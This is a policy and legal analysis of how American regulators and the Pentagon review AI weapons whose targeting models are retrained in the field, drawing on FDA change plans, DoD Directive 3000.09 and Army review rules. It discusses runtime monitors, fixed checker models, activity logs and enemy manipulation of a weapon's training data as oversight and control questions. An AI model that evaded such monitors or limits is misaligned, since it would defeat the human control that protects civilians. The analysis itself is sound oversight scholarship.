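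The law on these plans, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, contains two safeguards that would also suit weapons. First, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a bad device authorised by promising to improve it later. Second, if a new device is cleared because it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, it must be compared with the version of the existing device that the agency authorised, before any changes under the plan. This limits the drift that can occur when each version only has to resemble the last.

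The FDA also expects manufacturers to keep test data away from the model's developers, and asks how the manufacturers will evaluate high-risk groups of patients. It will consider plans in which software changes the model automatically, but suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for such changes. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be breaking the law, and the agency can seek to have the device seized.

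Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they enter the market. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. But a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Aviation regulators have been more cautious about online learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only models frozen at approval.

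### A change plan for a weapon

For a weapon that attacks tanks, a plan on the FDA's pattern might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the reviewer might approve |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Recognising tanks of the approved types when the enemy covers them with tyres, netting or metal cages |
| Changes that still need a review | New types of target, new kinds of terrain, or attacks closer to civilians |
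| Test data | Stored images that the people retraining the model never see, plus images of civilian objects that share the new disguise |
| Pass mark | An error rate on civilian vehicles no higher than a fixed limit, with separate limits for ambulances and buses |
| If the update fails | The unit keeps the previous version and informs the reviewer |

The test data are particularly important, because a crew in a hurry may not think of farm trailers loaded with tyres. Someone who writes the plan months earlier, under less pressure, can require tests on civilian objects with the same feature, whatever that feature is. To support a claim that the error rate on such trailers is below 1%, the model would need to classify about 300 independent images without a mistake. The unit would probably have to simulate many of those images.

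A plan like this could also meet the condition for repeated reviews. The reviewer does not have to predict everything the model might learn, because the unit may use only versions that fit the plan and pass its tests. But if the tests miss a dangerous error, the unit is still allowed to use a version that the reviewer would have rejected.

The medical comparison works well up to this point. In both cases, the reviewer can't know what data will arrive, but can decide in advance what a change is for, how to test it, and what result is good enough. This lets the reviewer do much of the legal work before anyone is waiting for the update.

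The comparison is weaker when an enemy is involved, because an enemy, unlike an illness, can study the software and look for ways to deceive it. The FDA does ask manufacturers how they will prevent malicious changes to their data, but that doesn't address an enemy that changes its disguises. An enemy that suspects a plan covers tyres, netting and cages has a reason to try another disguise. The reviewer could approve updates for "any disguise", but this would be hard to reconcile with the FDA's requirement that changes be specific and verifiable, and a narrower plan might be out of date within weeks.

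Hospitals also find out more about their mistakes than armies do. The FDA asks manufacturers to choose the most suitable standard for establishing each patient's true condition, and to explain how they will track misdiagnoses. Doctors can often examine the patient again. An army that attacks a vehicle behind enemy lines may never find out whether the vehicle was a tank, and it cannot add a mistake to the next test without knowing about it.

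Another difference is that the FDA is separate from the manufacturers it supervises, while weapons reviewers usually work for the same government that wants to use the weapon. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of each plan with its testing methods and performance requirements, whereas weapons reviewers' opinions are normally secret. If a unit skipped a test to get its weapon back sooner, no outside agency would be able to notice. A defence ministry could reduce this problem by giving the reviewers their own test data and the power to withdraw an approval, but the reviewers would still be part of the ministry.

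### Limits and records built into the weapon

Whichever approach a state chooses, the weapon has to stay within its approved scope when no reviewer is present. A 2018 Pentagon report recommended building the most adaptive systems with software that restricts them during operation to "allowable, predictable, and recoverable behaviors". The software that enforces these limits has to stay outside the part that learns, like the fixed checkers proposed for self-driving cars. It could limit where the weapon attacks, for how long, how many times, and how close to a hospital marked on the map.

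A fixed limit could also be a second model that nobody retrains in the field. It would detect only civilian vehicles and block any attack on one. If a retrained targeting model misclassifies 60 out of 1,000 lorries carrying tyres as tanks, and the fixed model identifies 90% of those 60 as civilian, only 6 errors remain. But the tyres might cause both models to misclassify the same lorries, in which case the fixed model would block far fewer of the attacks. It might also misclassify a disguised tank as a lorry and block an attack the crew wanted.

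A runtime monitor checks the weapon for signs of change. If a weapon that usually identifies three tanks a day identifies 40, either the model has developed a fault or the enemy has launched a large attack. The count alone is not enough to distinguish the two, but the monitor can pause the weapon and alert a person. Michael Meier, who teaches law at Georgetown, argued in 2016 that a weapon should stop and request guidance from its operator when it fails to perform as intended. He also wanted strong protection against tampering.

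The weapon could also report on its own learning. In 2017 Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described research into systems that would do this throughout their service life, so users could tell when a new legal review might be necessary. For example, the software could run each new version on a stored set of images and list every answer that had changed. A reviewer could start with those answers, though the list would cover only the kinds of object shown in those images.

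Kwik suggests that designers could require AI systems to record all their inputs and outputs, as flight recorders do on airliners, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. A ground vehicle could carry such a recorder, but a small attack drone destroys its recorder along with itself. The data is then lost unless the drone has already transmitted it, which enemy jamming may prevent.

Records of each version also help reviewers work faster. Pump Court Chambers advises manufacturers to design their tests so that every update comes with its own evidence of compliance. Without that evidence, a state may have to restart its review from scratch or refuse the update. The chambers assumes that the manufacturer makes the update. When a technician retrains the model at the front, the technician has to produce the evidence instead.

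### When every copy has learned something different

Armies do not usually test every rifle they buy to establish whether the design is lawful, because tests on a few rifles of the same design provide evidence about the rest. This does not work for a brigade with a hundred armed vehicles if each has retrained its own model. A lawyer who examines ten of them learns little about the other ninety. If each vehicle took two hours, reviewing the whole brigade would take 200 hours, and the first vehicles would have changed again by the time the lawyer finished.

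The brigade could automate part of this work by running every model on the same stored images each night and sending only the suspicious models to a lawyer. But if the test misses one unacceptable model in 20, and 20 of the hundred models have become unacceptable, an average of one will pass. Repeating the test the next night may not catch it, because an unchanged model will normally produce the same outputs from the same images.

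Differences between the models also make accident reports less useful. Kwik's commanders can learn from a neighbouring platoon's mistake because their drones use the same underlying algorithm. If each drone has retrained itself, a report from last week may concern a version that no longer exists, and six similar reports might describe one fault that all the models share or six separate faults.

The FDA distinguishes between changes that go to every device and local changes, such as a version for one hospital, and asks manufacturers to explain in advance what conditions would justify a local change. An army could similarly approve one version for forests and another for towns, so reviewers would examine two models instead of a hundred. Engineers would have to train these versions at a rear facility, so a crew might wait for a correction it could have made itself.

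A vehicle cut off by jamming could not receive a shared version. The military reason for letting a vehicle learn on its own is strongest in this situation, but reviewers cannot examine what it learns until it comes back.

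## What does Pentagon policy require when a fielded weapon changes?

The Pentagon's rules for weapons that change after approval are in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. They apply in addition to the legal review. One rule may require senior officials to approve the changed weapon again, and another requires engineers to retest it. The thresholds differ, so an update can need tests without needing another approval.

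The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but not unarmed platforms, mines or cyber tools. It therefore does not apply when the Navy retrains the recognition model on an unarmed mine-hunting drone. If the Navy used the same model to choose targets for an armed drone, the directive would cover that weapon and every later change to the model.

### Which weapons need senior approval

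Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before fielding, they check that lawyers have completed a legal review and that trained operators can understand the weapon and switch it off. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

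Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

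The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons probably matters most for field retraining. A drone can be semi-autonomous if its operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leaves the drone to engage the tanks in it. The directive's glossary excludes general classes of target from this term, even a particular model of tank, so a drone that attacks any tank of a given model is autonomous.

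Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

The exemption depends on both what a weapon can do and how the military intends to use it. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

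Engineers can retrain a semi-autonomous weapon's recognition model any number of times without a senior review, as long as operators select the targets. The directive's testing rules still apply to these weapons, but the lack of a senior review is a large gap if operators rely heavily on what the model shows them.

### When a changed weapon needs another approval

Paragraph 1.2.c(2) covers modified versions of autonomous weapons that have already passed the senior review. It lists five things to compare with the approved weapon: the system's algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments, and intended targets, and the countermeasures expected from the enemy. If these "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved", the modified weapon needs both approvals again.

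The directive does not define "substantially". DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* noted in June 2026 that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore have no past decisions to show how large a change has to be to count as substantial.

The paragraph is clearer that a changed weapon should be compared with the version officials approved, not with the previous version. A crew that gradually extends a weapon's targets from tanks to pick-up trucks will at some point have changed the target set substantially, even if each step was small. The Army's rule on legal reviews leaves more room to judge each modification separately.

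The five items also have a practical advantage, because a unit can usually say without testing whether it has changed the weapon's mission, environment or targets. A lawyer would need test results to decide whether an update has increased the risk to civilians.

But the risk to civilians is not one of the five items. Suppose retraining raises a model's error rate on civilian vehicles from 1% to 9%. The mission, environment, intended targets and enemy countermeasures are all unchanged, so the paragraph could cover this change only through the word "algorithms".

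The answer depends on whether "algorithm" includes the weights. Engineers often use the word for a procedure, such as the way a network turns an image into an answer, and retraining does not change that procedure. However, another part of the directive refers to algorithms that engineers can reprogram "on new input data". That suggests its drafters thought new data could change an algorithm, in which case the term would include the weights.

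### What engineers have to test

Section 3 of the directive sets out the testing rules. Before a weapon enters service, it goes through initial operational testing, in which troops try it under realistic conditions. After that, "any further changes" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The engineers have to:

1. Test the software with the best methods the Department has, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.
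2. Identify any new operating states and other relevant changes in the weapon.
3. Run further tests on each new or revised operating state, to establish how the weapon behaves in it.
4. Possibly repeat operational testing of the whole system, if the state transition matrix has changed.

The third and fourth steps apply "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing. The same phrase appears in the general rule on further changes. It could mean that the director decides how the military tests each change, or that testing is necessary only when the director orders it. The first reading fits the rest of the directive better, because a separate paragraph requires the armed services to test "any changes to the system" after initial operational testing, with no mention of an order from the director.

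A small update therefore needs some testing even if it clearly does not need a new approval. The testing's usefulness depends on what counts as a critical safety feature, which the glossary does not define. On a narrow reading, the term covers features such as the command that aborts an attack and the limit on where the weapon can operate. A retrained model could then pass every test while mistaking nine times as many civilian vehicles for tanks, because those features would still work.

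Another rule closes part of this gap. The service that owns the weapon must monitor it to identify when a change in its design or surroundings calls for more testing. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements, which include attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target, such as a farm trailer.

The monitoring rule also applies to weapons whose software has not changed. If the service moves a weapon approved for open country into a town, it may have to test the weapon again.

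### Are new weights a new operating state?

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A model's weights are a list of numbers, which is a vector, so a literal reading could make every retrained model a new operating state. On that reading, a brigade with ten units that each retrained a model nightly would create 3,650 new states a year, and the testing director could order tests on each.

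Engineers more often use the term for the mode a machine is in, such as searching or tracking. The glossary's definition of a state transition matrix, which describes a system's ability to move from one operating state to another, fits this meaning well. For a simple armed vehicle, the matrix might look like this:

| | To searching | To tracking | To attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| From searching | – | Yes | No |
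| From tracking | Yes | – | Yes |
| From attacking | Yes | No | – |

Retraining the vehicle's recognition model would not change any entry in this table. The vehicle could still attack only after tracking something, but it might now track and then attack a farm trailer it would previously have ignored. On this reading, the most dangerous kind of retraining error does not create a new state or a new matrix.

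The result is different if the matrix contains probabilities. Suppose the vehicle sees a lorry carrying tyres. Before retraining, the chance that it would move from searching to tracking was 0.4%, and afterwards it is 6%. The matrix has changed, so the whole system may need operational testing again. The glossary's word "ability" fits the yes-or-no table better, but it does not rule out probabilities.

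The answer may also depend on when the learning happens. In control engineering, a system's state is the set of quantities that change while it runs, such as its speed, and its parameters are the fixed numbers in its design. The weights are therefore parameters in offline learning but part of the weapon's state in online learning. An online learner would then keep entering states that nobody had tested. If the director required a test of each state, the military could not use online learning unless engineers had limited in advance what the weapon could learn.

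The general rule on testing further changes covers new weights under either reading. But the definition determines whether engineers only have to check that safety features still work or must also find out how the retrained weapon behaves.

### Fast updates, without a deadline or a pass mark

The directive treats the ability to update a weapon as a requirement, as well as a source of risk. Tests of weapons that use AI must confirm that their algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which nearly describes retraining. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". A weapon that nobody could update quickly might therefore fail the senior review.

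There is a good safety reason for this. If a weapon starts attacking farm trailers, the military needs to correct it quickly or stop using it. The directive also calls for weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", and a model that takes six months to replace will fail against an enemy that can change its disguises in a day.

But engineers also have to test each correction, and this requirement conflicts with the one for rapid reprogramming. A technician might retrain a model in an hour, but the unit could then need two weeks of realistic trials to support a low failure rate. It is unclear whether such a weapon meets the requirement for rapid reprogramming, because the technician reprogrammed it rapidly but the correction is not timely if the unit has to wait two weeks to use it.

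The directive sets no deadline for an update and no maximum error rate for the new version. It leaves such details to the testing director, who sets standards for testing changes after initial operational testing, and to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who issues guidance on how to test AI in weapons. A deadline or error limit could therefore exist in a lower-level document, such as one of the Pentagon's 2024 and 2025 manuals on testing AI-enabled systems.

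Without a number, the people who want the update will tend to argue that a quick test is appropriate, and the engineers may find it hard to show that it isn't.

### What commanders may change, and what a waiver covers

The directive places separate duties on combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American military operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. They must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways consistent with how those weapons were designed, tested and approved. A commander who lets units load untested models would struggle to meet this duty.

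Commanders also may not allow anyone to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption, unless the senior officials approve. For example, a gun that defends a base against drones is exempt because an operator supervises it and it fires only at equipment. If soldiers retrain it to fire at people who approach the fence, it loses the exemption, even if it still defends the same base. A semi-autonomous drone would also lose its exemption if a crew changed its settings so that it selected its own targets. Retraining the drone to recognise more kinds of vehicle would not by itself end the exemption, because the operator would still select the targets.

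In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the senior review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. As the directive is worded, the waiver does not cover the testing rules in Section 3. The services' duty to ensure that lawyers review a weapon's modification is also in a different section, so it too would remain in force.

The Pentagon must now notify Congress within 30 days of issuing one of these waivers, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence authorisation act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its likely duration. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress would not necessarily hear about a later extension, and suggest requiring an update when the Pentagon grants one.

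### Tyres on tanks under the directive

When a crew wants to retrain its weapon to recognise the tanks with tyres on them, the review required depends first on whether the weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous. If the crew selects every tank or formation that the weapon attacks, the weapon is semi-autonomous and the update needs no senior review. If the weapon finds and attacks tanks by itself, it is autonomous. The exemptions for defensive and non-lethal weapons do not cover an anti-tank weapon of this kind, so senior officials should have approved it before it entered service.

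The next step is to compare the retrained weapon with the one they approved. Suppose they approved it for use against two models of tank in open country, and expected the enemy to use netting and smoke:

| Item in the directive | What the update changes | Is the difference substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | The weights, but not the network's design or training method | Arguable |
| Intended missions | Nothing | No |
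| Intended environments | Nothing | No |
| Intended targets | Nothing, since these are the same tanks in disguise | No |
| Expected countermeasures | The enemy now uses tyres as well as netting and smoke | Arguable |

The service would probably conclude that the earlier approval covers the update, because tyres serve much the same purpose as netting and only a substantial difference counts. This conclusion would be stronger if the officials had approved the weapon for use against visual disguises in general, so whoever prepares the original request has a reason to describe the expected countermeasures broadly. A broad approval would work somewhat like the change plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices, but without the agreed tests that make those plans useful.

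If the service is unsure whether the weapon needs another approval, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a Pentagon body that supports the senior review. The directive sets no deadline for the group's advice.

If the update does need another approval, the procedure suits it badly. The officials must approve the weapon before formal development, which for smaller programmes begins after a preliminary design review, but a model that a technician retrains overnight has no such review. They must then approve the weapon again before fielding, although it is already at the front. They have no deadline, so a crew that needs the update within hours would depend on a waiver.

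The testing rules apply whether or not the change needs new approval. Engineers could run the new model on stored images, check that the abort command and the limits on the weapon's operating area still work, and look for new operating states. These tests alone could miss the most likely danger, that the model now mistakes trailers loaded with tyres for tanks. The monitoring rule is the best argument for testing the model on such trailers, because the service needs confidence that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements.

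Lawyers must also review the update. The directive requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of these weapons, not only of substantial modifications, but refers to other Pentagon rules for how to conduct them. The Army sets a higher threshold for review. Whether its lawyers could act within hours is a separate question.

### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No report of a new version had been found by 2 December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and there is no new wording on modifications and testing to compare with the 2023 text yet.

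The memorandum tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to put in place "rigorous" measures for testing AI systems and to ensure that people can control them. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which for a machine-learning system might well mean retraining it. Defence and intelligence officials were due by 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Those methods are meant to cover how agencies sustain high-security systems as well as how they first approve them.

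Another clause in the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor that retrained a targeting model, for example, could not send a substantially different version to drones at the front without approval. But the memorandum does not define a material modification, and the directive and the Army's rule also leave their thresholds undefined.

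Other statements from the Pentagon suggest that it would favour speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who took that view might interpret "appropriate" testing as brief testing.

A revised directive could also cover more kinds of software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out the attacks. If the Pentagon adopted this definition, retraining such software could require a senior review even if the weapons it directs stayed the same. A review would be justified because a single bad update could misdirect hundreds of drones at once.

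The annual review may not make the directive clearer about retraining, but it gives the Pentagon a regular chance to correct rules that do not work. Because the directive could change each year, a weapon could pass a senior review under one version and receive its next major update under another. The Pentagon would then have to decide which version's threshold applied.

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and the Pentagon aims to have it operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission includes building uncrewed systems quickly and helping forces adapt, and Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Under the 2023 directive, the duty to test changes falls mainly on the existing services, the special operations command and the defence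 agencies. If the new command acquires and retrains its own weapons, the Pentagon will need to specify who must test the retrained weapons.

### What Congress has asked for

A week after the President signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of updating the directive so quickly. He worried that a revision might speed up fielding, shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

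The letter asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops by their own weapons, and what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. It also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Another question was about enemies who might manipulate a weapon into attacking friendly troops or civilians, which is especially relevant to field retraining because an enemy can influence the data the weapon learns from. None of the questions dealt directly with how the Pentagon would test a weapon after an update.

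Gallego requested answers by 26 June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the week after the letter that none had arrived. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator had "always been in the loop". But the directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that need no operator once activated.

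Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive as a Pentagon official under President Biden, told NOTUS that the current version was written to accommodate new technology. He was not especially worried about a revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for failures that endanger its own troops, but it is less reassuring for mistakes that harm only civilians on the other side of the front, which a unit may never discover.

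The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed turning much of the policy into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and another on human oversight of the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the draft would write the existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

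These records would be useful for field retraining. If a weapon attacked a trailer, investigators could look up what the model had identified and compare it with how earlier versions classified the same image. The records would have to include which version was running. A central collection of near misses could also help engineers choose test images for other units' updates.

The House draft is less detailed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. They note that the Senate draft does not directly address the waiver process, so it is unclear whether waivers would survive if that draft became law. Both were drafts as of July 2026, and the final act could differ substantially.

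The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. A Senate staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the command would have "some test and evaluation authorities". Those authorities might speed up the testing of updates, but the command would then be checking weapons it also wants to use.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would provide the independent check. The draft makes the director's office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts. Frequent retraining would give the office far more versions to consider, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

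## Can reviewers keep pace with changes made in hours?

A crew that wants its weapon to recognise tanks with tyres on them may have a retrained model by morning. If the change is substantial, US Army rules require a legal office at headquarters to review the weapon again. In a post for the Lieber Institute, Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, who described the tyres scenario, call this arrangement "a single point of failure" that cannot keep up with how fast soldiers now adapt.

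### How a weapon gets through Army review

Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), sets out the U.S. Army's process. People who develop or buy a weapon submit it to the National Security Law Division in the office of the Judge Advocate General, the Army's most senior lawyer. The regulation covers off-the-shelf and rapid purchases, so a brigade cannot avoid review by buying a finished drone. The 1979 version, which the Department of Defense cited in its answers to the Swedish institute, already sent weapons to the Judge Advocate General.

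The Judge Advocate General may designate other offices to conduct legal reviews, and McKee and Colclough write that this can happen for specific systems. Otherwise, every request goes to the division. It can apply one standard to every weapon and learn from each case, but all requests wait in the same queue.

McKee and Colclough's evidence is the pace of innovation in Ukraine, where each side quickly answers the other's latest idea. They do not give the division's staff numbers, caseload or review times, but a hypothetical example shows why they may be right. Suppose a brigade's ten units each submit a retrained model every working day, and five lawyers each take two days to review one. The lawyers finish 2.5 reviews a day, so the backlog grows by 7.5. After 20 working days, 150 models are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait 60 working days, by which time its unit will have replaced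 it many times.

### Three proposals for faster review

McKee and Colclough want the Army to consider letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews. A brigade's legal adviser would draft a review while soldiers are still experimenting with a weapon, and the division would complete it after the Army acquired the weapon. During named combat operations, the Army would move more approvals to lower levels. The proposal suits a drone that a brigade is trying out, but it is less suitable for a weapon already in service, because a unit that retrains its model every night may have discarded a version before the division reviews it.

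They next propose delegating some categories of review to theatre level, to the commanders and legal staff responsible for Army forces in a region. In one version, an overarching legal review would cover the base system and the theatre would review its modifications. This version fits field retraining best, since the theatre's lawyers could start from an existing opinion and review only what had changed. The Judge Advocate General's power to designate other offices might let the Army try it without rewriting the regulation. As the Judge Advocate for US Army Europe-Africa, McKee knows what a theatre legal office can handle, though the proposal would also give such an office more authority.

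The size of the queue would largely depend on when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new review, which McKee and Colclough leave open. If every retrained model needs a review, one brigade produces ten cases a day. If only models that endanger civilians more than before need one, there might be a few cases a month, but someone would have to test every retrained model to find them. The Army may not be free to set the threshold alone. According to McKee and Colclough, a Pentagon-wide directive on the law of war requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, while the Army requires one for a modified weapon only if the change is substantial.

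The last proposal would keep review at headquarters but add a board with the power to set priorities and fast-track critical cases. Software, including AI, would screen the requests. The board could move an urgent update ahead of a routine purchase, but this would not reduce the number of requests waiting for review. Screening could reduce it if the software reliably cleared the easy cases, which depends on the information in each request. A request to recognise "the same tanks in a new disguise" looks routine, and the software could not tell from those words that the update might confuse the tanks with farm trailers loaded with tyres. Error rates on civilian vehicles would be more useful for screening.

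### What a unit lawyer would lack

Suppose the request reaches a brigade's lawyer at midnight. The crew reports that the new model finds 95% of the disguised tanks. Nobody has tested it on lorries carrying tyres, so the lawyer cannot tell whether it mistakes 3 in 1,000 of them for tanks or 60 in 1,000. The only technical expert available may be the technician who retrained the model, who is unlikely to be the best judge of its faults.

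The lawyer also advises the commander who wants the update. If the lawyer refuses it, soldiers in the same brigade may face tanks in the morning with a weapon that cannot detect them. McKee and Colclough would send final approval up the legal chain, which gives the lawyer some protection. But they would also lower the level of approval during combat operations, when the pressure is greatest.

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires legal advisers to be available to commanders, and the United States has not objected to it. This is a good reason to have lawyers near the front, but advising a commander differs from reviewing a weapon. A commander can reject the advice and go ahead, whereas a review protects nobody unless the reviewer can stop the weapon from going into use.

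Local lawyers may also disagree with each other. Suppose ten of them examine the same dangerous update independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

An office at headquarters with the same error rate would approve the bad update only 10% of the time, but its mistake would reach all ten units. On average, one unit in ten ends up with the bad update either way. Local review becomes clearly worse if engineers can take a rejected update to the next brigade, or if one lawyer's approval is enough for everyone, because the 65% chance of approval then applies to the whole force. The Army could reduce this risk by recording refusals where other reviewers can see them.

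Buchan's reading of Article 36 would allow a local review by someone who knows the law and understands the weapon. A brigade lawyer should know the law, but will find it much harder to understand a model that is a few hours old.

### What happens if review is too slow

Supporters of local review can reply that the alternative is often no review. A crew under attack will not leave a working update on a laptop for 60 days. The Army requires a new review only after a substantial change, so the crew can convince itself that the update is minor and use it without knowingly breaking a rule.

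Suppose units make 100 updates, of which 20 are dangerous. Headquarters has time to review 25 and catches 80% of the dangerous ones it sees. Unit lawyers can review all 100 but catch only half of the dangerous ones.

| Arrangement | Dangerous updates that reach the weapons |
|---|---|
| Headquarters reviews, and units wait for an answer | 1 |
| Headquarters reviews, and units load the rest anyway | 16 |
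| Unit lawyers review everything | 10 |

Review at headquarters is by far the safest choice for civilians if units wait for it, but 75 updates then go unused, 60 of them harmless, and weapons keep missing tanks. If units won't wait, a hurried review by a less expert lawyer is better than a careful one that covers only a quarter of the cases. The disagreement therefore depends on how soldiers would behave, and McKee and Colclough offer no evidence about that.

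The Army could limit the risk by letting a unit's lawyer reject an update on their own but requiring a second lawyer, outside that unit's chain of command, to approve one. A theatre office with someone on duty at night could provide the second review in an hour or two if it already had the original opinion and the new test results. Without the test results, it could do little in that time.

### Fewer people to oversee testing

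The Pentagon has cut the office that oversees realistic testing. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and to end its contractor support within a week. He estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year and described the work being cut as redundant or not required by statute.

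GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, shows what happened to the office's authorised civilian posts and the list of programmes it oversees:

| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts for land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The number of programmes on the list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post, counting administrative posts, rose from about three to nearly six in June 2025. It would have been about four by January if the list had stayed at 173. Land warfare, where a retrained ground vehicle would most naturally belong, has recovered only one of the 15 posts it lost.

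Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These are the views of staff affected by the cuts, but the loss of posts is documented. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted staff access to test data for about two months. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

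In an August letter, members of the Senate and House armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They put the earlier number of posts at 126, more than the 89 in the auditors' table. They also wrote that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Those reports were one of the few ways outsiders could learn how weapons perform in tests.

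None of this changes the rules on legal review, and the test office would not normally examine one brigade's overnight update. But lawyers depend on testers, and someone has to develop a method for testing frequent updates. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its policies to require iterative testing, with early involvement from testers and continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter, it had not yet addressed any of them.

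### What the speed-up orders cover

While the test office was shrinking, Pentagon leaders issued several orders to move faster. The one closest to field retraining is the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a July memorandum on drones that weigh up to 55 pounds. It lets colonels and officers of equal rank in the other services buy, test and train with these drones, including laboratory prototypes and drones that soldiers have built from approved parts. They may also approve a drone's cybersecurity. They may test autonomous drones in controlled environments, but only non-lethal ones.

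The memorandum calls for a purchasing strategy that allows "24-hour modifications by frontline personnel". Its plan for continuous adaptation includes software updates within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and quick command approval, and daily data collection for "nightly model retraining". Nightly retraining is therefore already a stated aim of American policy for small drones. The memorandum gives weapons boards 30 days to answer a request to arm a small drone, and a unit could retrain its model 30 times in that period.

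The memorandum does not mention legal review, but it does not exempt drones from it either, and Army Regulation 27-53 still covers them. A colonel who reads only the memorandum could easily miss this. A cybersecurity check can show that nobody has tampered with an update, but not whether the updated software misidentifies trailers as tanks.

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January calls for suppliers to deliver their latest AI models within 30 days of public release. One of its projects aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department would now treat as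 operational risks.

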